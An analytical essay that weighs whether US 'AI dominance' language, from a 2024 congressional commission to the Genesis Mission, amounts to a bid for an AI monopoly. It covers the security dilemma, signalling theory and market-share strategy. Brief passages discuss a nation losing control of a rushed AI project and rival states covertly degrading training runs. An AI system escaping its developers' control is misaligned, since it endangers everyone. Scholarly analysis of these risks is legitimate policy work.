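# US "AI dominance" language from the 2024 congressional commission to the Genesis Mission, and whether it amounts to a bid for monopoly

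## The official statements and what a bid for AI monopoly would be

Since November 2024, US official bodies have described artificial intelligence (AI) as a race that the country has to win. President Donald Trump has called for global "dominance" in AI. Both he and a commission that advises Congress have invoked the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. It is less clear what winning would mean. It could mean selling more AI than anyone else, or being the only country with a capability so powerful that no other country could resist its owner. The difference is enormous for a government in Beijing. Whether the United States is seeking that kind of monopoly is a separate question from whether a wary rival could reasonably conclude that it is, and the answers may differ.

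Five documents carry most of the language in dispute:

- 19 November 2024: the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), asked Congress for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence.
- 23 January 2025: Trump made AI dominance the policy of the United States in Executive Order 14179, which the Federal Register printed as *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025).
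- 23 July 2025: the White House released "Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan", as Ford (2025) reported in *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*.
- 24 November 2025: Trump created the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department programme to apply AI to science, in Executive Order 14363, which appeared in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025).
- 29 September 2026: Trump told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" where they had written "artificial intelligence", in an order that the White House published as *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026).

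### AGI and "Super Intelligence"

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across all kinds of mental work, unlike a system that does one job, such as reading X-rays. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's definition begins with systems "as good as or better than" people in every cognitive domain but ends with systems that "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". A machine that could do the work of a competent accountant, chemist or programmer would meet only the first standard. The difference affects how much a monopoly would matter. A rival's large supply of competent digital labour would be a serious economic problem for other countries, but its sole possession of something better than every human strategist and weapons designer would look much more like sole possession of the nuclear bomb.

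Superintelligence typically refers to a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, according to Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. Trump's order of September 2026 instead uses "Super Intelligence" for whatever federal law already counts as AI, meaning any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives people have set. That definition includes spam filters. The law firm Wiley Rein (2026), in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”*, advised clients that the order changes the government's vocabulary but not the scope of existing law. Trump also told his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, to propose a new statutory definition, so the meaning could still change.

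When the Energy Department announced a round of grants under the Genesis Mission, it said their purpose was to advance "the frontiers of Super Intelligence" in science. Giella found that six of the 12 projects it listed still have "AI" in their names, including "AI-extended Interfacial Separations". At least some of the money was going to specialised chemistry and geology, but a foreign analyst who took the headline at face value would conclude that Washington was paying for a machine cleverer than humanity. Since that September, the phrase "Super Intelligence" in a federal document has been almost no guide to whether the programme behind it aims at AGI.

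### The Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project began in 1942 under the US Army, with British and Canadian help, largely because scientists feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. It produced the bombs that the United States dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. For the next four years, no other country had the bomb. Congress tried to preserve this monopoly with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which restricted the sharing of nuclear information even with Britain. The monopoly ended when the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

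The Manhattan Project's original purpose was to avoid coming second in the race for an atomic bomb, and its success left the United States as the only country that had one. This history makes the comparison ambiguous when officials use it today. In the Genesis order, Trump likened the new effort to the Manhattan Project in "urgency and ambition", which describes the effort itself, but a reader in Beijing may think first of the bomb that only the United States had at first.

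The Action Plan, which the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, annotated in *Noteworthy* (2025), uses another precedent, the space race. The United States won the race to the Moon, but that kind of victory doesn't exclude rivals, and the Soviet Union went on launching cosmonauts and building space stations. American officials have therefore offered two models of winning, and a rival would have reason to fear only the one that shuts others out.

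### How much weight each document carries

The commission's report has the least legal force of these statements. Congress created the commission in 2000 to "monitor, investigate, and report" on the security implications of trade with China, and gave it no power to act. All 12 members voted for the 2024 report, which makes 32 recommendations "for congressional consideration". The AGI programme is first among the ten that the commissioners considered most important, but Congress is free to ignore any of them. The unanimous vote is decent evidence of opinion among Washington's China specialists, and a foreign analyst would be right to note it, but it is not a decision by the US government.

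Trump's own advisers wrote the AI Action Plan after his January 2025 order gave them 180 days to produce one. The plan describes its contents as "policy recommendations that this Administration can deliver". A typical entry assigns a task to a particular office, such as having the White House science office ask businesses which federal rules hold back AI. An agency then has to act on the entry with whatever powers and money it already has. The plan is a good guide to what the administration wants, but publishing it did not by itself change what anyone could build, buy or sell.

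An executive order is a directive from the president that requires executive branch officials to take or stop some action, according to Ballotpedia's *Executive Order* entry on the Genesis Mission. The Genesis order gave the Secretary of Energy 270 days to try to show a first working version of a national computing platform for science.

An order has less reach than its language tends to suggest, though. It cannot change a statute, which is why the "Super Intelligence" order asks for draft legislation. It also does not govern the states or Congress. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, responded by ordering state agencies to keep using the term "artificial intelligence", and Representative Ted Lieu predicted that Congress would keep using it too. The next president can also undo an order. Trump revoked Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI and then, in Order 14179, told agencies to suspend, revise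 or rescind actions taken under it that hindered the new policy.

An executive order also cannot provide funding. Under the Constitution, the Treasury can pay out money only if Congress has passed a law setting it aside for a purpose, called an appropriation. The Genesis order makes its instructions subject to appropriations in seven places. The only cost it assigns outright is that of publishing the order, which the Energy Department must pay.

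Appropriations are better evidence of a state's intentions than speeches. Scholars of international relations call an action a costly signal if a state would be unlikely to take it without meaning what it says. Appropriating tens of billions of dollars for a state AGI laboratory would be such a signal, but a government could put the word "dominance" in a preamble without intending to pursue it.

Federal spending can also understate the size of a national AI effort. Only a government could have paid for the atomic bomb in 1942, but private companies build America's most advanced AI. The White House's summary page for *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) gives Washington the job of creating conditions in which "private sector-led innovation can flourish". Export controls also need little new money. The Commerce Department issues these legally binding rules under powers that Congress has already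 granted. Anyone who looked for a monopoly bid only in orders and appropriations would miss export controls, which affect Chinese firms most directly.

### Leadership, dominance and monopoly

Leadership means being ahead of others in capability, market share or standards without preventing them from following. A bid for monopoly is an attempt by one state to be the only holder of a decisive AI capability and to keep others from getting it. A decisive capability is one that would let its owner prevail over other states in war, or in the economic and scientific contests that underlie war. Being the only country with a particular chatbot would not count, because it would not give that country power over others.

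The American documents use the word "dominance", which could mean either leadership or monopoly. Order 14179 has "leadership" in its title and "dominance" in its statement of policy. In his preamble to the Action Plan, quoted in a breakdown by the Harvard Kennedy School, Trump called for dominance that is "unquestioned and unchallenged", which sounds closer to monopoly. The wording doesn't settle which is meant, but a real bid for monopoly would have to contain three elements.

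The first is an aim to be the sole owner of the capability, or for others to have so little of it that they could never contest the owner's position. Wanting to be first is not enough, since almost every state with a technology industry wants that.

A bid also needs a programme able to reach the decisive capability first. This means people, computing power, money and direction, all devoted to that capability rather than to AI in general. The state need not own the laboratories, but if private firms do the work, it must be able to steer them or take control of what they make.

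The last element is denial, which means keeping others from getting the technology. It could take the form of export controls on chips, secrecy about methods, limits on who may use the best models or, in the extreme case, sabotage. Without denial, whoever gets there first has only a head start. The US atomic monopoly lasted only four years, even though it was protected by secrecy and a statute.

A country can lead the world in AI without any of this. Suppose that an invented country, Arden, makes the best AI for reading medical scans. Its hospitals keep excellent records, its universities train good engineers, and three of its companies compete hard with one another. The government runs no laboratory and has set no target. The companies sell to anyone who pays, including hospitals in Arden's chief rival, and publish enough of their methods that foreign firms match each product about a year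 after it appears. By then Arden's companies have a better one. Arden's ministers may even boast at trade fairs that their country dominates the field, but they aren't trying to be the only ones with the technology, have no programme to build a decisive capability, and put up no barriers against anyone else.

Now suppose Arden's parliament funds a secret laboratory to build AGI, its cabinet resolves that no other country may have it, and its customs officers start seizing advanced chips bound for other countries. Arden would now be making a bid for monopoly, even if its market share did not change that year.

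Real cases fall between leadership and a monopoly bid, and they are hardest to classify when a state denies technology to a rival. A state may withhold its best chips to stay two years ahead without expecting to stop the rival for good. By the definitions above, this is more than leadership because it hinders others from following, but less than a monopoly bid because the rival still reaches the same capability later. The rival should worry less about the delay if the capability is only commercially useful and it just loses sales than if the capability is decisive, since two years may then be enough for the leading state to prevail.

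The boundary is also unclear when the would-be holder is a group of countries. The summary of *America's AI Action Plan* looks forward to "an enduring global alliance" built on American AI, and to stopping adversaries from "free-riding" on it. Sharing with allies rules out a monopoly in the strict sense, but that distinction would matter little to a country outside the alliance.

### What a state intends and what a rival can infer

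The three elements describe what a state is doing, but a rival has to judge that from outside, with partial evidence and a strong interest in not being wrong. Even friendly governments find this hard. In the CNAS annotations, Vivek Chilukuri, director of the think tank's technology programme, saw a tension between calling publicly for "dominance" and asking allies to build on American technology. Chilukuri added that foreign governments were already anxious about depending on American cloud providers.

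Evidence of a bid for monopoly is stronger if it would be unlikely from a country that wanted only to lead. Race language is weak evidence, because a president might use it to pursue either market share or a monopoly. The Genesis order also promises to "secure energy dominance", which is not generally read as a plan to deny other countries energy. Acts that make little sense for a mere market leader, such as refusing profitable sales, are better evidence. Evidence against a bid for monopoly would include acts such as selling a rival the best equipment, which a would-be monopolist would have little reason to do.

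A rival can also justify preparing for a bid on much less evidence than it would need to believe that one is under way. Suppose that precautions would prevent the loss a rival would suffer if a US monopoly bid caught it unprepared. They are worth taking when that loss, multiplied by the rival's estimate of the probability of a bid, is greater than their cost. If the loss would be fifty times the cost (an invented figure), any probability above 2 per cent is enough. A Chinese planner could therefore think that the United States is very probably not seeking a monopoly and still recommend a crash programme in domestic chips.

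American officials would see such a programme as a rival hurrying towards the same capability rather than as a precaution. They would have their own reasons to spend more and tighten controls, which would raise the Chinese planner's estimate of *p*. Political scientists call this a security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety look threatening to another and provoke a response. The harm from a faster race therefore belongs in *C*, along with the programme's budget. A Chinese or American planner who leaves it out will prepare too readily.

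## The case that the United States is bidding for a monopoly

A suspicious rival could reason its way to the hostile reading in five steps:

1. American leaders say they want a position in AI that no other country can contest, which leaves no room for a peer.
2. The model they invoke was a secret weapons programme, and it left the United States as the only owner of the atomic bomb.
3. While they talk this way, they restrict China's access to the chips it would need to keep up.
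4. Nobody in Beijing can check what Washington would do with AGI once it had it.
5. If a lead in AGI could be permanent, a rival that wrongly trusts the United States loses far more than one that wrongly fears it.

The rival should therefore act as though the United States were bidding for a monopoly. American leaders' statements, the precedent they choose and the chips they withhold are all evidence about American aims. The problems of verification and permanence would arise with any country in the lead, however harmless, so they aren't evidence of what the United States wants. If the whole argument is right, China has good reason to take precautions, but there is still only partial evidence that Washington wants a monopoly.

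### Aim, precedent and denial

A president who wants dominance to be "unchallenged" seems to be ruling out peers, since a peer is a country that could mount a challenge. Trump has also proclaimed "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes as an example of the race narrative. A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, objects to the race metaphor because it suggests a finish line, a loser and perhaps a decisive edge for the winner. A foreign planner might agree that the metaphor is bad and still think it fairly describes what American leaders believe.

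The Manhattan Project's history supports the hostile reading, as does its outcome. The United States continued the project after the original fear of a German bomb had gone. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen argues in *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races* that the project's leaders should have questioned what they were doing once they knew that neither Germany nor Japan had a serious rival effort.

The journalist Garrison Lovely searched the commission's 793-page report for evidence that China was racing to build AGI. In Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* (2024), he reported finding only a handful of mentions of AGI, all in passages recommending that the United States race to build it. Commissioner Jacob Helberg nevertheless told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". Officials in Beijing knew better than anyone whether that was true. If they knew it was false, the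 claim that the United States was acting defensively would have looked to them like a pretext.

They could also have concluded that the commissioners were sincerely wrong. Lovely recalls the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians warned that the Soviet Union had more nuclear missiles than the United States. New intelligence then showed that the Soviets had four intercontinental missiles and the Americans had dozens. A planner who remembers that episode has reason to consider panic as an explanation before ambition.

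Export controls on advanced chips provide the element of denial. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote in August 2026 of the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals", as Rendall and colleagues note. Zuckerberg doesn't speak for the government, but a rival may not make that distinction. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, cite Xiao's research on how Chinese military researchers reacted to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind system that beat the best human players at the board game Go. The military researchers treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. Anyone who already sees the companies as the national programme won't be reassured to hear that private firms do most of the work on AI.

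### The security dilemma

Even if the American government wants only to be safe, its precautions could alarm China. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) describes this problem in detail. Jervis contrasts relations between countries with life inside one, where a householder can put bars on the windows without worrying anyone except burglars. Before the First World War, Britain needed a large navy to protect its shipping, but the same ships could seize German colonies and cut off German trade, so Germany had reason to fear them whatever the British intended. AI can also be used for both defense and attack. A system that can find weak points in American computer networks so that engineers can repair them can probably find weak points in Chinese networks too.

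Leaders often fail to see how their precautions look to other countries. Jervis's example is a 1949 Senate hearing on the treaty that created NATO. Secretary of State Dean Acheson said the treaty was aimed solely at armed aggression, and that any nation that felt threatened should remember the biblical line about the guilty fleeing when nobody pursues them. By this reasoning, a country that objects has shown itself to be an aggressor. An American official who thinks the same way about AI will take China's alarm as proof of its ambition.

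Washington would struggle to reassure a rival even if it tried. Patell and Guest point out that the rival would have to believe both that the advanced American systems it knows about could not, or would not, help to destroy it, and that there were no others. Developers can't yet make their systems reliably refuse dangerous requests, and they have good reasons to keep their methods secret. Ruling out hidden systems might mean letting foreigners track computing power across the United States. Rendall and colleagues observe that planes and missiles are much easier to count, and even experts measure the abilities of AI systems badly.

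Even a perfect inspection would reveal only the present. Jervis stresses that leaders cannot bind their successors, so a Chinese planner who trusted every word from the current president would still have to guess about the next one. AGI makes this worse, because a government's ambitions may grow along with its power. Patell and Guest add that promises of restraint are suspect, because a state that planned to exploit AGI would make the same promises. It would gain even more than an honest state from being left alone until it was ready, so it would give up quite a lot to have others believe it.

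### What the winner could do with its lead

How much a rival should fear being second depends on how long the lead would last and what the leader could do with it. Gwern asks Americans who favour a race "Then what?" if the United States reaches AGI a year or two before China. Its success would show everyone else that AGI is possible, give them a reason to hurry and leave them something to copy or steal.

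Gwern lists several options for the United States. It could hack Chinese AI projects on a huge scale, or lobby the United Nations to ban rival AGIs and approve air strikes on the Chinese mainland. It could share the technology with China or license it. Or it could do nothing and enjoy a year of economic growth above 10 per cent before Chinese systems arrived. Gwern intends the list as a challenge to American hawks, who seldom say which option they would choose, and expects governments to choose some easier stopgap.

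The same list is much more worrying from Beijing. Hacking and air strikes might preserve the monopoly, whereas licensing and inaction would let it lapse. A government that had spent a fortune to come first would have a motive to keep its lead. The atomic precedent is somewhat reassuring, because the United States did not attack the Soviet Union between 1945 and 1949 to stop it from building a bomb. John von Neumann, a mathematician who had worked on the Manhattan Project, favoured a preventive strike. Gwern thinks that a strike might have kept American nuclear supremacy in theory but was never going to happen, though a Soviet planner in 1946 could not have been so sure.

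A short lead might be enough if the winner used it quickly. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 essay series Situational Awareness, that being "a year or two or three" ahead on superintelligence could be militarily decisive. He compared this to the 1991 Gulf War, in which the American-led coalition had better sensors, stealth aircraft and guided weapons. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks.

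Unlike Iraq, however, China has nuclear weapons. To gain what strategists call a decisive strategic advantage, the United States would have to be able to get its way against any opposition and keep that position indefinitely. Patell and Guest think it is far from clear that this is possible, because the United States would need to reduce the expected harm from nuclear retaliation to a level it could bear. The political scientist James Fearon, cited by Rendall and colleagues, argues that a nuclear state could take countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Others expect spies to soon erase any lead.

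This case is weakest where it assumes that AGI would give the winner a decisive advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that the case for racing depends on the same assumption, and that losing is far less frightening without it. Their reasoning also applies to the fear of a rival's race. If AGI cannot deliver a lasting advantage over a nuclear power, China would be poorer and weaker than it hoped if it came second, but it would survive and could catch up.

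A planner who is unsure may still decide not to wait. Jervis thinks the fear of being exploited drives the security dilemma more than anything else, and compares Britain and Austria after the Napoleonic Wars. Britain was an island with stable politics, so it could wait until an aggressor's intentions were plain before acting. Austria had strong neighbours on every side and would already have been in grave danger by then, so it reacted to small disturbances that Britain ignored. A country that believes an AGI monopoly would be permanent is in Austria's position, because by the time it has proof of American intentions it may be unable to resist.

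Jervis also shows that both kinds of mistake do harm. In the 1930s the British took Hitler for a man with limited and legitimate grievances, which helped bring catastrophe on Europe. The French had been much more suspicious of Germany in the 1920s, and that may have caused needless hostility. Trusting a rival too much is the worse mistake only if a country can recover from an arms race but not from a monopoly.

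### How a rival would read an American AGI project

In March 2025, less than four months after the commission's report, three Americans with close ties to the AI industry warned against a Manhattan Project for AGI in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They were Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They argued that the United States could not hide such a project, that China would see it as a bid for monopoly, and that it would invite sabotage.

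An AGI project would be harder to hide than the Manhattan Project, which the US Army kept secret from the public and from Germany, although Soviet spies got in. Satellites can photograph the enormous data centres and power supply that an AGI project would need, and Congress would probably have to debate the funding. Rivals would have years of notice, so the United States would arouse the same fears as a secret weapons programme, with little of the secrecy that protected the Manhattan Project.

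*On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, a summary of the strategy on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, describes two ways in which a hurried project could threaten other states. The country running it might lose control of its AI and endanger everyone, or it might succeed and have an AI capable enough to threaten its peers' survival. The argument doesn't depend on American malice, because a Chinese planner who couldn't tell whether the Americans were reckless or predatory would still have a reason to stop the project. Methods of stopping it range from covertly degrading training runs, the long computations that produce a model, to physically damaging the machines. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call the resulting stand-off "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and believe it already describes relations between the leading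 AI powers.

Other researchers disagree about the sabotage. Patell and Guest place Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang at the high end of opinion on how likely preventive conflict is, and Burdette and colleagues at the low end. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either China or the United States going to war with a nuclear-armed state over activity that looks harmless. They expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. They also note that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba.

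These doubts concern how a rival would respond, and they do much less to weaken the claim that it would see the project as a bid for monopoly. A rival's planner who thinks that bombing American data centres would be insane might still see such a bid and recommend a crash programme in reply. The project would not have to be close to success to provoke a reaction. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) warns that the mere perception that a rival is on the verge of AGI could be destabilising, because states would act on rumours.

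### Whether words are cheap

The main objection to inferring a monopoly bid from American language is that it is cheap talk, the game theorists' term for statements that speakers lose nothing by making and so might make whether or not they are true. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two ways leaders can make themselves more believable. They can tie their hands, by committing themselves so publicly that voters will punish them for backing down, or sink costs, by spending money in advance on something such as moving troops. In Fearon's model, leaders who send either kind of signal never bluff.

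Talk of dominance seems to commit the government to little. It costs nothing to publish, and the word is so vague that a president could apply it to a modest lead in chatbot sales and lose few votes.

Trager (2010), in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, modelled crises in which a threatened state can build arms, find new allies or strike first, as well as give in or stand firm. He found that an adversary's statements can then change how the state judges its intentions, even if making them carries no direct penalty. An American boast might drive China into a crash programme, so it plausibly carries some risk for the United States. But Trager also found that determined states sometimes keep quiet, and a government planning a monopoly might be wise to talk about sharing until it had one. American presidents have less room to keep quiet than most leaders, because they need Congress to fund anything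 large.

A stronger reply to the objection is that official words can bind agencies and budgets. Trump's January 2025 order put advisers and agencies to work, which a campaign speech would not have done. In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek (2020) adds installment costs to Fearon's scheme. These are costs that a state commits itself to paying later, and they fit government programmes well. If the United States announces a nuclear base in an allied country, observers will consider the expected years of upkeep as well as the cost of construction. Quek estimates that upkeep at about $260 million a year for a base in a NATO country. An announced AGI programme would be believable for the same reason, if observers expected the spending to continue.

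That expectation is the weak point because, as Quek notes, a government can sometimes stop paying, and it then needs some other commitment to make its promise credible. Much federal research can be stopped this way because it depends on yearly appropriations. In Quek's experiments on how people judge such signals, installment costs added credibility only when they were high, and a low-cost signal was no more credible than a free one. If foreign planners think like Quek's subjects, they will find an order that gives officials new tasks but little new money hardly more credible than a speech.

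### A worked example

A hypothetical example illustrates how much the language of dominance should change a careful rival's estimate of US aims, and how much more an actual programme would change it. In the example, a planner initially thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the United States is aiming at monopoly. The planner also thinks that a government with that aim would use the language of dominance 90 per cent of the time, and a government without that aim 60 per cent of the time.

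If 100 governments fit this description, 20 would want a monopoly, and 18 of those would talk about dominance. Of the 80 that didn't want one, 48 would also talk about dominance. So 18 of the 66 governments using the language, or about 27 per cent, would be after a monopoly. The speeches have therefore raised the planner's estimate from 20 to 27 per cent.

A closed crash programme, combined with measures to deny the technology to others, would be much stronger evidence. If 70 per cent of would-be monopolists did both, but only 10 per cent of other governments, that would be 14 of the 20 and 8 of the 80. The estimate would then rise to 14 out of 22, or about 64 per cent.

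| What the planner sees | Chance of seeing it if the aim is monopoly | Chance of seeing it if not | Estimate that the aim is monopoly | Precautions pay if the feared loss is more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | – | – | 20% | 5 times their cost |
| Dominance language | 90% | 60% | 27% | 3.7 times their cost |
| Closed crash programme with denial | 70% | 10% | 64% | 1.6 times their cost |

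The result for language depends on how often harmless governments and would-be monopolists each talk about dominance. If 85 per cent of harmless governments would do so, hearing such language barely moves the estimate, to 21 per cent. If would-be monopolists tend to hide their aim and only half of them use such language, hearing it should lower the estimate to 17 per cent.

A planner can also give repeated statements too much weight. Treating five dominance statements as five independent pieces of evidence would raise the planner's estimate of the chance of a monopoly bid from 20 per cent to about 65, as high as the crash programme would raise it. This would be a mistake if most of the statements came from one administration that had settled on a vocabulary, because after the first statement the others would have been likely whether or not it was seeking a monopoly.

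Even a 27 per cent chance can justify precautions if the loss they would prevent is more than about four times their cost. A country that expected an American monopoly to end its independence would consider the loss far greater than that.

Such a country would have taken precautions at 20 per cent too, when the loss had to be only five times the cost to justify them. Dominance language changes the decision only for a planner whose feared loss is between 3.7 and 5 times the cost of precautions. A planner who believes that an AGI monopoly would be permanent would take precautions almost entirely because of that belief, so milder speeches from Washington would change little in Beijing.

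The type of precaution matters more. A domestic chip industry is expensive, but it is useful even if the fear is groundless. An attack on American data centres could start a nuclear war. If war were certain, and as bad for the rival as an American monopoly, the attack would be unjustified even if the rival were sure that the United States was seeking a monopoly.

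## The cases that it is not: market leadership and domestic politics

In June 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, told an Amazon Web Services conference in Washington that the United States would have won the AI race if American technology was "say, 80 percent of global compute" in five years, MeriTalk reported. Compute is the processing power that AI runs on. A country that met this target would be the world's main supplier of AI, but its customers would have AI too.

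Administration officials generally explain dominance this way. Critics of the technology industry say instead that companies and their allies talk about a race because it gets them money and lenient rules from Washington. If either explanation is right, a Chinese planner who interprets the language as a bid for monopoly has misunderstood it.

### A race for customers

Sacks thought winning had three parts. American companies must out-innovate everyone else, so the government should "let the private sector cook". The country must also build the most AI infrastructure, which Sacks said depended mainly on permits and electricity. Finally, it needs the largest ecosystem of partners, developers and customers who use its technology and build on it. Sacks said Washington found this last part hard to grasp because regulators want to restrict and control, while Silicon Valley companies win by getting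 others to adopt their products.

Other officials have said much the same. Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior policy adviser on AI, said that "the metric is market share" across the whole "stack" of chips, models and applications, according to Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025). In a July 2025 statement quoted by the law firm Katten, Secretary of State Marco Rubio wanted America to remain "the dominant force" in AI and the world to keep running on American technology. The Commerce Department also treated supplying other countries with American technology as a way to strengthen US dominance. When it let two companies in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia buy advanced chips, it said the approvals would promote "continued American AI dominance".

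Vice President JD Vance had taken a similar line in Paris in February 2025. He promised that American AI would remain the "gold standard worldwide" and that the United States would be the "partner of choice" for other countries, according to the Washington Examiner's *JD Vance praises AI as ‘most promising’ technology seen ‘in generations’*. In remarks carried by The Journal, he said that being the leader "doesn't mean we want to or need to go it alone". But while he offered other countries the use of American AI, he also said the administration would make sure that companies built the most powerful systems in the United States, according to Fox Business' *Vance tells world leaders AI must be 'free from ideological bias'*.

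The argument for chasing market share relies on network effects, which make a product more useful as more people adopt it. Suppose a hospital in Jakarta is choosing between American and Chinese chips. The American ones come with CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its chips, which engineers have used since 2007. The hospital can easily hire programmers who know it and download tools that others have written. Its programmers then write more tools, which make American chips more attractive to the next hospital. Technical standards tend to settle around whatever most people already use, so a latecomer must either copy the leader or persuade customers to rewrite their software. The leader's sales also pay for research on the next generation of chips.

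A supplier in this position wants as many foreign users as possible, because any buyer it turns away may go to Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, and take its developers along. In July 2025 Sacks said that if Huawei had 80 per cent of the market in five years, it would mean "we did something very, very wrong", according to the Washington Examiner's *White House AI czar says US must outcompete China in technology innovation*. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* notes that he has also argued it is better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to have more reason to make its own. A state seeking sole ownership of a decisive capability would be unlikely to want its main rival as a customer.

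Kratsios (2026) made the fullest official version of the argument in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*. He told governments in New Delhi that American companies could build them large, independent AI infrastructure: "They build it; it's yours." He said these governments could keep sensitive data inside their borders, adapt American models to their own languages and keep developing their own national champions. He also said the United States was not pursuing "vendor-lock-in", where a customer cannot leave a supplier without great expense. According to him, more than three quarters of the billion people using America's leading AI platforms were already outside the United States.

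Kratsios also "totally" rejected global governance of AI. A rival could take this as a refusal to accept any limit on American power. But the United States also endorsed the summit's Delhi Declaration, which Brookings (2026), a Washington think tank, took as a sign that the country might support voluntary cooperation while opposing formal global institutions.

The market argument makes most sense to someone who doesn't expect AI to give one country a sudden and permanent advantage. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* compares an economic race to securing oil and a military one to building nuclear weapons. A government preparing for war with AI weapons would guard its best systems even from neutral countries, which might leak them. Krishnan has dismissed the idea that AGI will arrive soon as a harmful "distraction" that is now "effectively proven wrong".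 If he is right, the United States loses customers and gains little by withholding chips.

By contrast, according to Transformer, many of Biden's officials came to think that AGI might arrive soon and suddenly, and that whoever had it first would keep a lasting advantage. They therefore tried to slow China down by restricting its access to chips. The Trump administration now wants to sell, but it could change its mind for the same reason, and Trump's slogan that whoever wins AI wins suggests that not everyone in it shares Krishnan's view. A Chinese planner may believe what Kratsios said in New Delhi and still doubt that the US will keep the offer open after the next breakthrough.

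### What a dominant seller could do

Sacks's own speech went beyond market share. He wanted "a large compute differential between the United States and China", did not want advanced chips going to "our global adversaries", and warned that losing the race would change the world's balance of power. These remarks suggest that he valued market share partly for what it did for American military strength.

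The target of 80 per cent is also less purely commercial for compute than it would be for most goods, because companies need compute to build AI as well as to run it. If American technology supplied four fifths of the world's compute, China would have at most the remaining fifth, plus whatever Washington let it buy. That might be enough for ordinary business but too little to match the largest American training runs. Better engineering could make up some of the difference. Even so, a government that pursued market share could gain much of the same control over its rival as it would by denying it compute.

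Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025) reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said selling chips to China was "mortgaging our future as a country". Krishnan replied that the sales took revenue from Huawei and so slowed its technical progress. Any company that wins a sale does this to its competitors, so his argument is compatible with ordinary commerce. But both men would hold China back, Amodei by refusing to sell it chips and Krishnan by selling them, so a listener in Beijing could reasonably conclude that they disagreed only about the method.

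Axios reported that Beijing had just told its big technology companies to stop buying Nvidia's chips. The ban is only modest evidence that Beijing fears depending on the United States, because it could also have been meant to give Huawei a protected home market.

The fear would be reasonable in any case. If a country runs its hospitals, banks and tax offices on foreign AI, the supplier's government could block repairs or new chips during a dispute, or threaten to do so to win an argument about something else. Kratsios's offer would reduce this danger, because Washington could cut off a rented cloud service more easily than a data centre that another country owned. But chips become outdated within a few years, and the owner would need American permission to replace them with the best new ones. Network effects also make a supplier hard to leave, whatever the seller intends. The magazine *Phenomenal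 World* (2025) goes further and describes the export of the American stack as serving "grander imperial ambitions".

Depending on another country's technology is still less dangerous than facing its monopoly of a decisive capability. A dependent country can build its own chips and models, though slowly and at great expense, while a country facing a monopoly might never catch up. A country as large as China can also do much of this building before any dispute begins. If "dominance" really means market leadership, Beijing has good reason to fund a domestic chip industry but very little reason to consider anything as dangerous as sabotage.

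### Race talk as a sales pitch

In 2017 Sam Altman, a co-founder of OpenAI, asked American intelligence officials for billions of dollars of public money. He said OpenAI needed it because China had already begun an "AGI Manhattan Project". One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". Transformer retells this story from *The New Yorker*. Seven years later, the commission also invoked the Manhattan Project.

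The article draws on *When the Chips Are Down* (2026), a paper by the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors, one of whom wrote the article. The paper traces how the technology industry used the story of a race with China to promote policies including export controls, military partnerships and lighter regulation. Its history begins in 2017, when the Chinese government published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. Its evidence comes from newspaper advertisements, white papers, congressional testimony, government contracts and the careers of officials.

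Some companies wanted government business. Just after Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang of Scale AI took out a full-page ad in *The Washington Post* telling him that "America Must Win the AI War". Less than two months later Wang co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, which warned against a Manhattan Project for AGI. The two positions are compatible, since a company can sell the Pentagon a great deal of AI without such a project. Wang had earlier told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as the United States on AI. The Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. In those years Palantir, a data analysis company that also warned of foreign rivals, won defence contracts worth up to $10 billion, and Scale won one for $249 million.

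These figures show that the companies prospered while talking about China, but not that the talk was the reason. AI improved enormously between 2021 and 2024, and the Pentagon would probably have asked for more money anyway.

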